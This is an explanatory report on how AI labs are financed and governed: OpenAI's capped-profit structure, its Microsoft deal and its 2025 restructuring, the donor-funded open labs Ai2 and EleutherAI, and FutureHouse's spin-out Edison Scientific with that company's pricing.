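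Microsoft's investment gave it access to OpenAI's technology as well as a capped claim on profits. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3, then its leading language model, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft had exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology, and its access now extended to any AGI that OpenAI might build. Microsoft could also place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI over three years. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged in court that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee.

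Microsoft also earned money by selling cloud computing to OpenAI, which ran its models on Azure. Microsoft had exclusive rights as OpenAI's cloud provider until 2025. Computing was OpenAI's largest expense even in 2018, so much of the money it raised went to Microsoft, its biggest investor, as payment for services. The cap limited only what Microsoft could receive from OpenAI's profits, so it did not apply to Microsoft's sales of cloud computing or of its own AI products, such as the Copilot assistant.

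Microsoft also had a defensive motive. In an internal email from April 2022, Nadella worried that Microsoft could become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The Next Web concludes from this that the investment was a bet on Microsoft's survival and had little to do with the nonprofit's mission. Nadella instead testified that Microsoft took risks when no one else was willing to sponsor the lab, and that its spending went well beyond the $13 billion. Both accounts can be true, and neither requires Microsoft to have treated the money as a gift.

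### The API

When OpenAI set up the company, it planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Fifteen months later, on June 11, 2020, it released its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3.

OpenAI changed its mind because of its investors. It has since explained that by 2020 it could not raise more capital without showing that its technology could earn revenue before AGI. So the API was meant mainly to persuade investors, and secondarily to cover costs.

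A customer sent the API text in English and received a continuation of it. Customers could show the model what they wanted by including a few examples in that text, or adjust the model by training it on their own examples. This made one model useful for many products that OpenAI would never have built itself. The first testers included the search company Algolia, the study app Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit.

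In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access when it could have released the model for anyone to download:

- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- Models of this size were so expensive and difficult to run that only larger companies could have used a download, whereas an API opened them to small businesses too.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse, because it could withdraw access from a customer but could never recall a published model.

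OpenAI backed up the third reason with controls. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to prevent abuse. It worried most about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and preferred those that kept a person in the loop, limited the length of the output or restricted the topic. It said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam or deception.

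Secrecy let OpenAI police its customers and also protected its sales from competitors, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. The nonprofit's founding certificate had said that it would "seek to open source technology for the public when applicable", wording loose enough to allow exceptions.

 

OpenAI opened the API in stages. Selected companies tested it free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), and the launch announcement gave no prices. A separate programme for academics had drawn tens of thousands of applicants by September. OpenAI admitted very few of them at first and gave priority to research on fairness and representation. Its early academic partners included the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab that gives its models away.

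OpenAI's published revenue figures combine the API with ChatGPT, so they do not show what the API earned alone. Sacra estimates that OpenAI had raised about $13.3 billion by the time its combined revenue reached roughly $1 billion in 2023, so investors paid for most of the research that produced GPT-3's successors.

OpenAI reports that its revenue then grew to $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024 and later to $2 billion a month. By the end of November 2026, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), no higher than two months earlier.

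### The nonprofit's control in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had formal authority to overrule every investor, and it used that authority on November 17, 2023, when it fired Altman as chief executive. Directors cited what they called a "consistent pattern of lying", along with concerns about safety procedures.

By the next day, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drafting papers for a new company for Altman and anyone who followed him. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer made this threat much more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him resigned. Nadella acknowledged that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, though the outgoing directors formally appointed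 its members.

Microsoft gained an observer at board meetings but still had no vote. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to its technology and could hire its staff, which gave it more influence than an ordinary board seat would have.

The employees' stakes in the company probably mattered too. Investors then valued it at $80–90 billion, and Aprill and colleagues suggest that the protest would have meant more if the employees had not stood to profit. A nonprofit that pays its researchers in shares of a subsidiary gives them a financial reason to side with the subsidiary when the two disagree.

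### Why OpenAI gave up the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It said that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted to back it but at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

Some investors made part of the money they put into OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 conditional on its completing a restructuring. The board therefore had to choose between dropping the caps and losing money it had already included in its plans. Over the same period, OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to $300 billion.

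OpenAI's explanation is believable, but OpenAI was also the party that wanted the change. Investors could also compare OpenAI with its competitors. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a form that doesn't cap investors' returns, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) points out. A fund that could buy uncapped shares in one leading lab had little reason to accept capped shares in another.

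The December plan went beyond the caps and would have made the nonprofit a wealthy shareholder without control of the lab. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes both sharp public criticism of that part and calls for the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, argued that OpenAI was replacing a strict duty with a weak one. The old agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, while directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

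On May 5, 2025, after opposition from critics and regulators, OpenAI withdrew its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It kept its plan to end the caps on investors' returns, and investors got the ordinary shares they wanted.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general on October 27, 2025, and announced the next day that it had finished restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the company.

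| Holder | Share of the company in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26%, plus rights to further shares |
| Microsoft | About 27%, worth about $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% |

Microsoft's figures imply that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held 32.5% of the company before recent funding rounds diluted its stake. All shareholders now gain in proportion to their holdings, and there is no longer a profit level above which the surplus goes to the nonprofit.

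Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* reports that Microsoft was the biggest holdout among the investors. Microsoft had many rights to bargain with. It gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and in return OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft kept its share of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verifies that AGI exists. It also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever comes first.

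The Foundation controls the company through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also hold back a new model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board and not the company's, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. The other members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the company's.

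Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, but sees other signs that the nonprofit may not be overseeing the company independently. There is good reason to take that concern seriously, since nearly everyone who oversees the company for the Foundation also sits on the company's board.

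### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old terms, the nonprofit stood to receive very little unless OpenAI succeeded enormously, in which case it would receive nearly everything. It now has a fixed share of any outcome.

| Total that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part at the 2023 targets | Nonprofit's part after four 20% rises | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
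| $500 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $442 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,731 billion | $1,442 billion | $520 billion |

The table assumes that all the targets rise together and that holders share the money in proportion to their targets until OpenAI has met them. It leaves out inflation and the investors who arrived after 2023. Those investors' claims would have reduced the nonprofit's portion under the old terms, and their shares dilute its stake under the new ones.

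At the 2023 targets, the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares if OpenAI pays out less than about $363 billion in total. After four rises in the targets, that threshold is about $754 billion. The nonprofit therefore got a reasonable deal if OpenAI becomes a very successful but normal company, but it gave up a very large sum if AGI produces profits of many trillions.

The critics mostly argue from the second expectation, which OpenAI once encouraged. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, recalls Altman saying that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have it. Zvi argues that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion, where the old terms favoured the nonprofit most. He dismisses as silly one projection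 that values the company at $30.9 trillion.

One reply is that if investors would not have funded OpenAI on the old terms, the nonprofit accepted a smaller share of a larger company, though nobody can know how OpenAI would have done without that funding. Another is that the Foundation can sell some of its shares to pay for grants, whereas it would have received the old remainder only after OpenAI had paid investors hundreds of billions of dollars.

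Neither reply proves that 26% was the right figure. Before the restructuring, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* estimated that the nonprofit's profit rights were worth at most $78.5 billion, half of the company's valuation at the time, and that its legal control was worth something more. By that measure, 26% of the shares plus continued control is plausible, though well below the maximum.

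### The OpenAI Foundation in December 2026

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. On December 31, 2025, its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The total comes from a tax filing, which the New York Times reported on December 1, 2026 in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The value has probably changed since then. OpenAI put the stake at more than $180 billion after a funding round in 2026.

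At the start of 2025, the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand. Its new wealth is almost all unrealised and depends on the price of one company's shares. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly 0.02% of its assets at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because it held ordinary shares for only the last two months of the year.

The OpenAI Foundation has since hired staff and set up three programmes, which it lists as life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026.

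The Foundation does not build AI. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, complained that "this gloriously funded nonprofit is not developing AGI", and Musk says he paid for it to do so. OpenAI answers that the Foundation controls the company that is developing it. Money now flows differently from how the founders planned in 2015. Customers and shareholders pay for the research, and the charity gives away wealth it receives from the business.

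### Did investors accept a real limit?

OpenAI's history can support the claim that investors will fund a lab that promises them no return. Microsoft invested $13 billion without getting a board seat, under an agreement that let OpenAI reinvest every dollar. When Musk's lawyer remarked that a $92 billion target was "not bad", Nadella replied that the lawyer should write "92", "zero" or "negative" as possible outcomes.

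Venture investors everywhere invest without guaranteed returns. OpenAI's unusual condition was the cap, which cost its first investors very little. Their returns were capped at a hundredfold gain, which a speaker on *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of a Chicago Booth economics podcast, called "almost infinite return". A cap lowers an investor's average return only if some possible outcomes exceed it, and in 2019 few people would have given those outcomes much weight.

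OpenAI did better than that. Ignoring dilution, someone who invested at a $3 billion valuation would have had a hundredfold gain by 2025, when the company was worth $300 billion. The cap, which had looked too high to matter, might have started to limit returns within six years.

Microsoft's cap of seven times its money is harder to dismiss, because it turned out to be a real limit. When the restructuring finished, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, more than the $92 billion target or the $110 billion that target would have become after one 20% rise. However, Microsoft is a poor guide to how other investors would behave, because it also received licences, cloud revenue and protection against Google, which a pension fund or venture firm could not have used.

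The later financial investors are a better test of whether investors will accept a cap, and they asked for ordinary shares. That does not prove they would have refused any cap. They were buying at valuations in the hundreds of billions of dollars, behind earlier investors with large claims, and they could buy uncapped shares elsewhere. A smaller lab with simpler terms might have kept a cap for longer. OpenAI's investors accepted caps while a large profit was a remote possibility or while they were also getting something else, and the caps ended once large profits looked likely.

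## Ai2 and EleutherAI: labs that stayed nonprofit and gave their models away

OpenAI relied on donations for three years. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research lab in Seattle, has relied on them since 2014. EleutherAI, a much smaller lab that began as a group of volunteers on a chat server, has relied on them since it became a charity in 2023. Both labs publish their language models for anyone to download, and neither has sold investors a claim on its profits.

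### Who pays for Ai2

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 a year before OpenAI launched. His company Vulcan funded it at first, and his estate took over after he died in 2018. Ai2 now relies mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. His sister Jody Allen chairs the fund's board and sits on Ai2's.

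The tax returns in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* show how completely Ai2 depends on gifts and grants.

| Year | Total income | Part from gifts and grants | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $53.0 million | 100.0% | $43.6 million |
| 2022 | $103.2 million | 99.8% | $97.3 million |
| 2023 | $110.9 million | 99.6% | $110.9 million |
| 2024 | $205.8 million | 99.0% | $145.4 million |

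Over these four years Ai2 received about $470 million in gifts and grants, more than three times the cash donations OpenAI received in its whole history. All of Ai2's other income came to $2.8 million.

Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024, nearly three times what OpenAI spent in 2018. That is a large sum for a research charity, but Anthropic, at its 2026 rate, spends as much in about 28 hours. About $75 million of Ai2's spending went on pay and benefits. Another $30 million went to its four largest computing contractors, according to Siviq, a website that republishes tax return details. Ai2 also had a surplus of $60 million that year, and the value of its property and equipment rose by about the same amount. Much of that increase was probably computers, though Ai2 also moved offices around then.

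Ai2 has little saved up. Allen endowed it with $125 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), but the legal entity that now runs Ai2 started 2021 with net assets of less than $1 million. At the end of 2024 it had about $31 million in cash and savings, enough to cover less than three months of spending. It can plan a long project only if it trusts its main donor to keep giving.

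That donor used to give Ai2 an overall budget each year, but Ai2 now has to propose projects to the fund. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that they expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over developing open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

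The fund's size would make it hard to keep paying for everything. At its launch, the Fund for Science and Technology (2025) planned to give at least $500 million over four years to bioscience, the environment and AI together. That minimum averages $125 million a year, less than Ai2 alone spent in 2024. If the fund paid out 5% of its assets each year, roughly what the law requires of a private foundation, it would give $155 million a year across all three fields. Some of this money already goes to applied work elsewhere. Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026) reports that the fund is backing a project of nearly $95 million to design biological molecules with AI. About half of that goes to the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience charity that Paul Allen also founded.

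Ai2's largest known source of outside support is a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 (2025) announced that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had awarded the project $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* calls the package "funding and infrastructure", so some or all of Nvidia's share is probably equipment. The total averages about $30 million a year, a fifth of Ai2's 2024 spending, and the project also supports researchers at four universities. OMAI suggests that a nonprofit lab can get a substantial government grant if it promises to publish everything.

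Google also became a donor in November 2026. It is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits, Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*. Ai2 will use the money to adapt NeuralGCM, Google's AI weather model, to project the climate up to 50 years ahead, and will publish the result as open source.

Ai2 depends less on one donor than it used to, but it also has less freedom. When it had a yearly budget, it could move people and chips to a new idea mid-year. Grants for a climate tool or scientific models are given for a specific purpose, as they are in a university department.

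### What Ai2 gives away and what it charges for

Ai2 publishes its models' weights, training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Many developers of "open" models publish only the weights. Ai2's main model families are Olmo, which handles text, and Molmo, which also handles images.

The extra material allows research that nobody could do with the weights alone. In an example from Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), researchers searched Olmo 3's training data for questions from the tests that developers use to compare models. They found that reworded copies of test questions can make models appear to have improved more than they have. They would have needed the developer's cooperation to check this for a closed model.

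Ai2's models are well behind the best. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo until he left in 2026, describes them in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of their size, and says fully open recipes for the later stages of training are "about as far behind as they ever have been". Interim chief executive Peter Clark said in May 2026 that Ai2's work proves "you can be open and still operate at the frontier", but Lambert's account is more convincing because he helped build the models and is proud of them. He thinks they mattered as research infrastructure, since outside researchers could use Ai2's published recipes to ask very specific questions about training.

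Ai2 also runs online services:

- Semantic Scholar is a free search engine for scientific papers, which programmers can also query through an API.
- Asta is a set of AI agents that help scientists search the literature and form hypotheses.
- Skylight detects illegal fishing, and EarthRanger tracks wildlife for conservationists.
- The Playground lets visitors try Ai2's models in a browser.

These services earn very little. Ai2's royalties and licences brought in $233,276 in 2024, according to Siviq, enough to cover about 14 hours of the institute's expenses. EarthRanger has some paying users, since Cause IQ's *Ai2* lists "Earthranger service revenue" among the institute's activities for 2023. But it earned at most $437,130 that year, which was Ai2's total income apart from gifts and grants. The 2024 return reports no taxable income from unrelated business, so Ai2 has hardly had to consider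 whether a charity owes tax on selling access to a model.

The service closest to a commercial product is AutoDiscovery, part of Asta. A researcher uploads a dataset, and the system generates hypotheses, tests them and shows the code and statistics behind each result. Ai2 (2026) calls it a "managed solution", a term software companies use for paid products. Ai2 will report any 2026 income from it in a tax return due in 2027.

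Ai2's accounts are weak evidence of how much a nonprofit could earn from API access, because Ai2 has barely tried to sell any. It tells job applicants that "we're not here to make profits". It would also struggle to charge much for using Olmo while the weights are free to everyone.

Ai2 filed an ordinary charity's return for 2021 and 2022 but a private foundation's return for 2023 and 2024, probably because so much of its money comes from one source. Private foundation status would also make it harder for Ai2 to put a large API business in its own subsidiary.

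### Who received the money from Xnor.ai

People from Ai2 have also started companies. One of them, Xnor.ai, made image-recognition software that could run on small, cheap devices. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, more than Ai2 spends in a year. GeekWire calls the sale one of Ai2's biggest commercial successes.

Little of that money seems to have reached Ai2's research budget. An older charity of the same name reported income of only $1.85 million for 2020 and no net investment income, according to ProPublica's *Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. The entity that now runs Ai2 had less than $1 million in net assets at the end of that year, so it had not kept any large payment, though it could have received one and spent it within months. When a company is sold, the money goes to its shareholders, who in this case were presumably the founders, employees with shares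 and outside investors, and perhaps one of Allen's own companies.

Ai2 did later receive some money of this kind. A donor had given it stakes in AI2 Holdings and AI2 Incubator Partners, whose names suggest that they hold shares in start-ups connected with the institute. Ai2's 2024 return records sales of these stakes for about $9.6 million and $0.7 million. Together, the sales brought in 44 times what Ai2 earned from royalties and licences, and equalled about 7% of its spending. Ai2 cannot raise this much every year, because its remaining stakes were worth only $3.8 million at the end of 2024.

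A nonprofit lab therefore makes money from a spin-out only if it owns shares in it or is given some, and even then it can't control when the money arrives. Ai2 did gain two executives through Xnor.ai. Ali Farhadi, a co-founder, went to Apple with the company and returned in July 2023 as Ai2's chief executive. Sophie Lebrecht, who had worked with him at Xnor.ai and Apple, became Ai2's chief operating officer.

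### The departures of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff of roughly 200 that Farhadi and Lebrecht were leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Asked why Farhadi could not do that at Ai2, Hilf said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donors' money. Hilf added that Ai2 already had the money for all its 2026 programmes.

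Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Lebrecht, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten people had gone from Ai2 to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. They joined a group under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that builds advanced models to make Microsoft less reliant on OpenAI.

Ai2 described "a small number of departures". Ten people are about 5% of its staff, but a lab can lose much of its ability to train a large model when a few experienced people leave together. Clark said in March that Ai2 had a broad team with the expertise to carry on and remained committed to its work with the NSF and Nvidia. In May he presented the slower pace as an advantage, saying that as a nonprofit, Ai2 could stay with a hard problem for a long time even when the work was "not tied to short-term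 outcomes".

Hilf blamed the cost of frontier research, while GeekWire's sources also pointed to the fund's new preference for applied work. The difference matters for other nonprofit labs. If cost was decisive, no likely donor could have kept these researchers, because they wanted to work with billions of dollars' worth of chips. But a donor who liked open models might have kept many of them on roughly the old budget if the fund's preference was decisive.

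Lambert's recollections give some support to the second explanation. He writes that after Olmo 3 came out in 2025, "it was clear that some changes were coming", and that he never got another big project in his area started. So at least one senior researcher had difficulty with work even on Ai2's previous scale, which was well below that of the leading companies. But Farhadi's stated reason was the chance to go beyond "what a frontier lab can do alone", which Ai2 could not have offered him under any donor.

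Staff pay may also have mattered. Ai2 paid Farhadi about $2.1 million in 2024, but it could not offer him shares. A year before the departures, Ted Schmitt, who runs Ai2's conservation work, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Ai2's engineers could almost certainly earn more at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. He said they stayed because they cared about the work, though "that only goes so far".

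### Ai2 in December 2026

Ai2 seems not to have named a permanent chief executive by early December, but it is still training and releasing models. On November 30, it released Olmicro, a set of five small language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the first of four releases in a week. All five models share the same design and training recipe, so researchers can compare how abilities develop as models get larger and training goes on. Training models this small costs a tiny fraction of what a leading company spends on a new model.

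OMAI continues under Noah Smith, a senior research director who stayed, and in the spring it started using a new computing cluster. In May, Clark listed four areas: understanding how AI systems behave, AI for scientific research, AI for robots, and AI for the environment. Recent Ai2 job advertisements fit that list. *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* describes plans for 2027 to build a single open framework for training and testing robots, under the roboticist Dieter Fox. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a position on a project with the Allen Institute to apply open language models to data on individual brain cells, beginning with Alzheimer's disease. Both projects are closer to the fund's interests than another large general-purpose model would be.

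Ai2 is also looking for more partners. Its job posting *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* seeks a manager for a "reinvigorated partnerships function" who will decide which outside organisations to approach. A lab with a guaranteed yearly budget has less need for this role.

### EleutherAI and the $100 million offer

EleutherAI began in July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened its API for GPT-3 but kept the model private. Stella Biderman, who now runs EleutherAI, argued that a model's developers should not control who can study it. She and others on Discord, an online chat service, set out to build an open equivalent to GPT-3.

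They did it in their spare time, on computers that other organisations let them use for free. They published a large training dataset called the Pile at the end of 2020, and then a series of models. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in early 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. According to EleutherAI, it was for a time the largest open-source language model.

The group got surprisingly far on free labour and free chips, but its members could not keep it up. In a post that The NonProfit Times quotes, EleutherAI's leaders wrote that the biggest obstacle was doing cutting-edge research while working forty hours a week elsewhere. So in early 2023 they set up a charity that could pay people. Its supporters have included the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI, and the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

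Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute* gives EleutherAI's annual revenue as $2.8 million and its assets as $845,000, and the charity has 15 full- and part-time staff. Its revenue is about 2% of what Ai2 spent in 2024.

Some time before February 2025, a prominent venture capitalist, whom The Chronicle of Philanthropy does not name, promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman declined the offer, which was more than 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget.

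The story comes from Biderman, and the investor was promising to raise the money from others, which is less certain than having it. Even so, the offer shows how much a lab can give up when it cannot issue shares. EleutherAI had no product and almost no assets, so the investor must have been interested in its people, its reputation and the chance that they would build something valuable. Donors gave the same group less than $3 million a year. Brockman had noticed a similar gap among OpenAI's contacts in 2018.

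Biderman turned the money down because she wants some AI experts to have no "vested financial interest in its commercial success". As a result, EleutherAI has lost staff to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hired them at three or four times their pay.

OpenAI's example has made fundraising harder too. Biderman says that large foundations ask her how they can know that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI". EleutherAI's refusal of $100 million is a good answer, but a donor may still worry about what a later board would do. Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the donor could object.

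EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models because, according to Biderman, other organisations with far bigger budgets now do so. EleutherAI's annual budget was half the roughly $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had cost to train its chatbot's model, a figure many people took as proof that good models had become cheap.

EleutherAI instead studies how models learn, maintains software that other researchers use to train and test them, and looks for safeguards that survive when users modify an open model. In 2023 it published Pythia, a set of models released with their checkpoints and the order of their training data. Pythia became a standard tool for studying how models learn, and Ai2 designed Olmicro for similar research on newer kinds of model. People have downloaded EleutherAI's models more than 100 million times.

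## FutureHouse and Kyutai: nonprofit labs that moved paid access into new companies

Ai2 and EleutherAI have hardly tried to charge for their models. FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco that builds AI agents for scientists, and Kyutai, a nonprofit in Paris best known for its voice models, also began by giving their work away. In 2025, people from each lab set up a company to sell what the lab had developed. By the end of that year, each company had raised $70 million from investors.

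### FutureHouse's free platform

Sam Rodriques, a bioengineer, and Andrew White, a former professor who worked on AI for chemistry, founded FutureHouse in 2023. They wanted to build an "AI scientist", a system that could take a research question, form hypotheses, run experiments, analyse the data and write a paper. Most of its money came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. FutureHouse also lists Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation among its supporters.

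FutureHouse was a small lab. It had revenue of $20.1 million and spent $2.5 million in 2023, according to Lucidodata, a site that republishes tax return data. Impala's *FUTURE HOUSE INC* lists revenue of $4.5 million and spending of $9.5 million for 2024. The lab ended that year with net assets of $12.7 million, enough for about 16 months of spending at the 2024 rate.

FutureHouse could work this cheaply partly because it didn't need to train a leading general-purpose model. Anthropic's *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude* describes it as a customer. An agent of this kind is an existing model with instructions and tools, such as a search engine for scientific papers. FutureHouse still has to pay the model's supplier each time somebody uses the agent.

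On May 1, 2025, FutureHouse opened a public platform with four agents. Crow answered questions from the scientific literature, Falcon wrote longer reviews, Owl checked whether anyone had tried an idea before, and Phoenix helped plan chemistry experiments. Scientists could use them free in a browser or through an API, as Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues (2025) explain in *FutureHouse Platform*. The same day, Rodriques (2025) wrote on X that FutureHouse might start charging later, depending on how people used the platform, and invited anyone who needed higher usage limits to get in touch.

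In *Announcing Edison Scientific* (2025), Rodriques and White write that they were "inundated with requests for rate limit increases" that they could not support. Senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had also shown interest. On November 5, six months after FutureHouse's platform opened, the two founders announced Edison Scientific, a for-profit company that would take over the platform and charge heavy users.

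### Why FutureHouse did not sell access itself

Rodriques and White argue that building a product, setting up payment systems, marketing the product and supporting customers are "not the right use of our philanthropic funding". Investors would pay for that work and could supply much more money much sooner. Donations could then go to basic research that nobody else would fund.

They were right about the speed. Six weeks later, Edison announced a $70 million seed round (an early sale of shares in a new company), nearly three times FutureHouse's total revenue for 2023 and 2024. Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and an unnamed biotech investor led the round, according to *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025).

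The argument about donations is weaker if a lab only wants a simple paid tier. A seller normally recovers the cost of billing and support through its prices, so donors would only have to cover the startup costs. Suppose a lab spends $1 million to set up payments and support, then earns $100,000 a month after running costs. It recovers the $1 million in ten months and then has $1.2 million a year for research. FutureHouse users who only wanted to ask more questions might have supported a service like that.

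Drug companies need much more. *Building AI-Native Biopharma* (Rodriques, 2026) describes a version of Edison's software that connects to a company's private data, meets an outside security standard and lets customers train the underlying models on their own experiments. Edison had to pay engineers and salespeople to develop this before it could know how many companies would buy it. A charity with $12.7 million would have been risking a large part of its donations.

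### Who runs Edison and what FutureHouse receives

Rodriques and White said they would run both organisations "for the time being", with "strict controls" to manage conflicts of interest and prevent self-dealing (using the charity to benefit themselves or their company). They did not say what the controls were. A later team page from Edison Scientific still describes Rodriques as director and chief executive of both.

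Besides the founders, Tony Kulesa links FutureHouse and Edison Scientific. He was a founding board member of FutureHouse and is a partner at Pillar VC, which invested in Edison when it was founded. Edison has listed him as its executive director.

FutureHouse calls the two "independent organizations" with separate governance. Because Rodriques is chief executive of both, that independence depends heavily on the other members of FutureHouse's board. He has an interest on each side whenever the two negotiate over technology or staff. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2019 and at least published its rule on who could vote on such conflicts.

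FutureHouse does not seem to have said publicly whether it owns shares in Edison or receives royalties from it. In describing the relationship, FutureHouse mentions access to Edison's technology and a shared office, neither of which brings in money for research.

Donors had paid to develop the platform that Edison took over. An American charity may not give valuable property to its founders' company for nothing, so FutureHouse should have received something of comparable value. Access to Edison's tools could be part of that. FutureHouse's 2025 tax return may show more, because charities must report some of their dealings with companies linked to their officers.

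### Edison's prices from 2025 to 2026

Edison's first new product was Kosmos, an AI scientist released on the day FutureHouse announced the company. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a research aim, and it typically works for 12 to 48 hours. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write that one run reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of analysis code. By their evaluation, 79.4% of its conclusions were accurate. Seven scientists who tested it estimated on average that a run did about six months of their work. Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and warn that Kosmos often pursues findings of no scientific interest.

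Kosmos cost $200 a run, or 200 credits at $1 each. Edison said this price was heavily discounted and would probably rise. The table is based on announcements by Edison and FutureHouse.

| Date | Terms for ordinary users | Terms for academics |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | All agents free on FutureHouse's platform, with usage limits | The same |
| November 2025 | Kosmos at $200 a run; credits at $1 each | Some free use of Kosmos |
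| December 2025 | $200 a month for 650 credits; paid API access; 10 free credits a month without a subscription | 650 free credits a month |
| May 2026 | No new subscriptions on the old terms; new Kosmos by application only; 10 free credits a month | A single grant of 2,000 credits |

Edison Scientific's *Get Edison* describes the tiers before the change in May. Subscribers paid about 31 cents for each of their 650 monthly credits and $1 for each extra credit, while companies negotiated their own prices. Academics received the same 650 credits free, which covered three Kosmos runs. They could also apply for grants of 20,000 credits, enough for 100 runs.

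In December 2025 Rodriques and White said academics would get their monthly credits "indefinitely", but added, "I can't promise we'll keep this up forever, but we will try." Edison ended the allowance five months later and replaced it with 2,000 credits, equal to about three months of the old allowance or ten Kosmos runs. An undated *FAQ* from Edison Scientific describes another academic offer, with 10 credits a month and a one-time bonus of 650 that expires after 30 days, so the terms may have changed more often than the announcements show.

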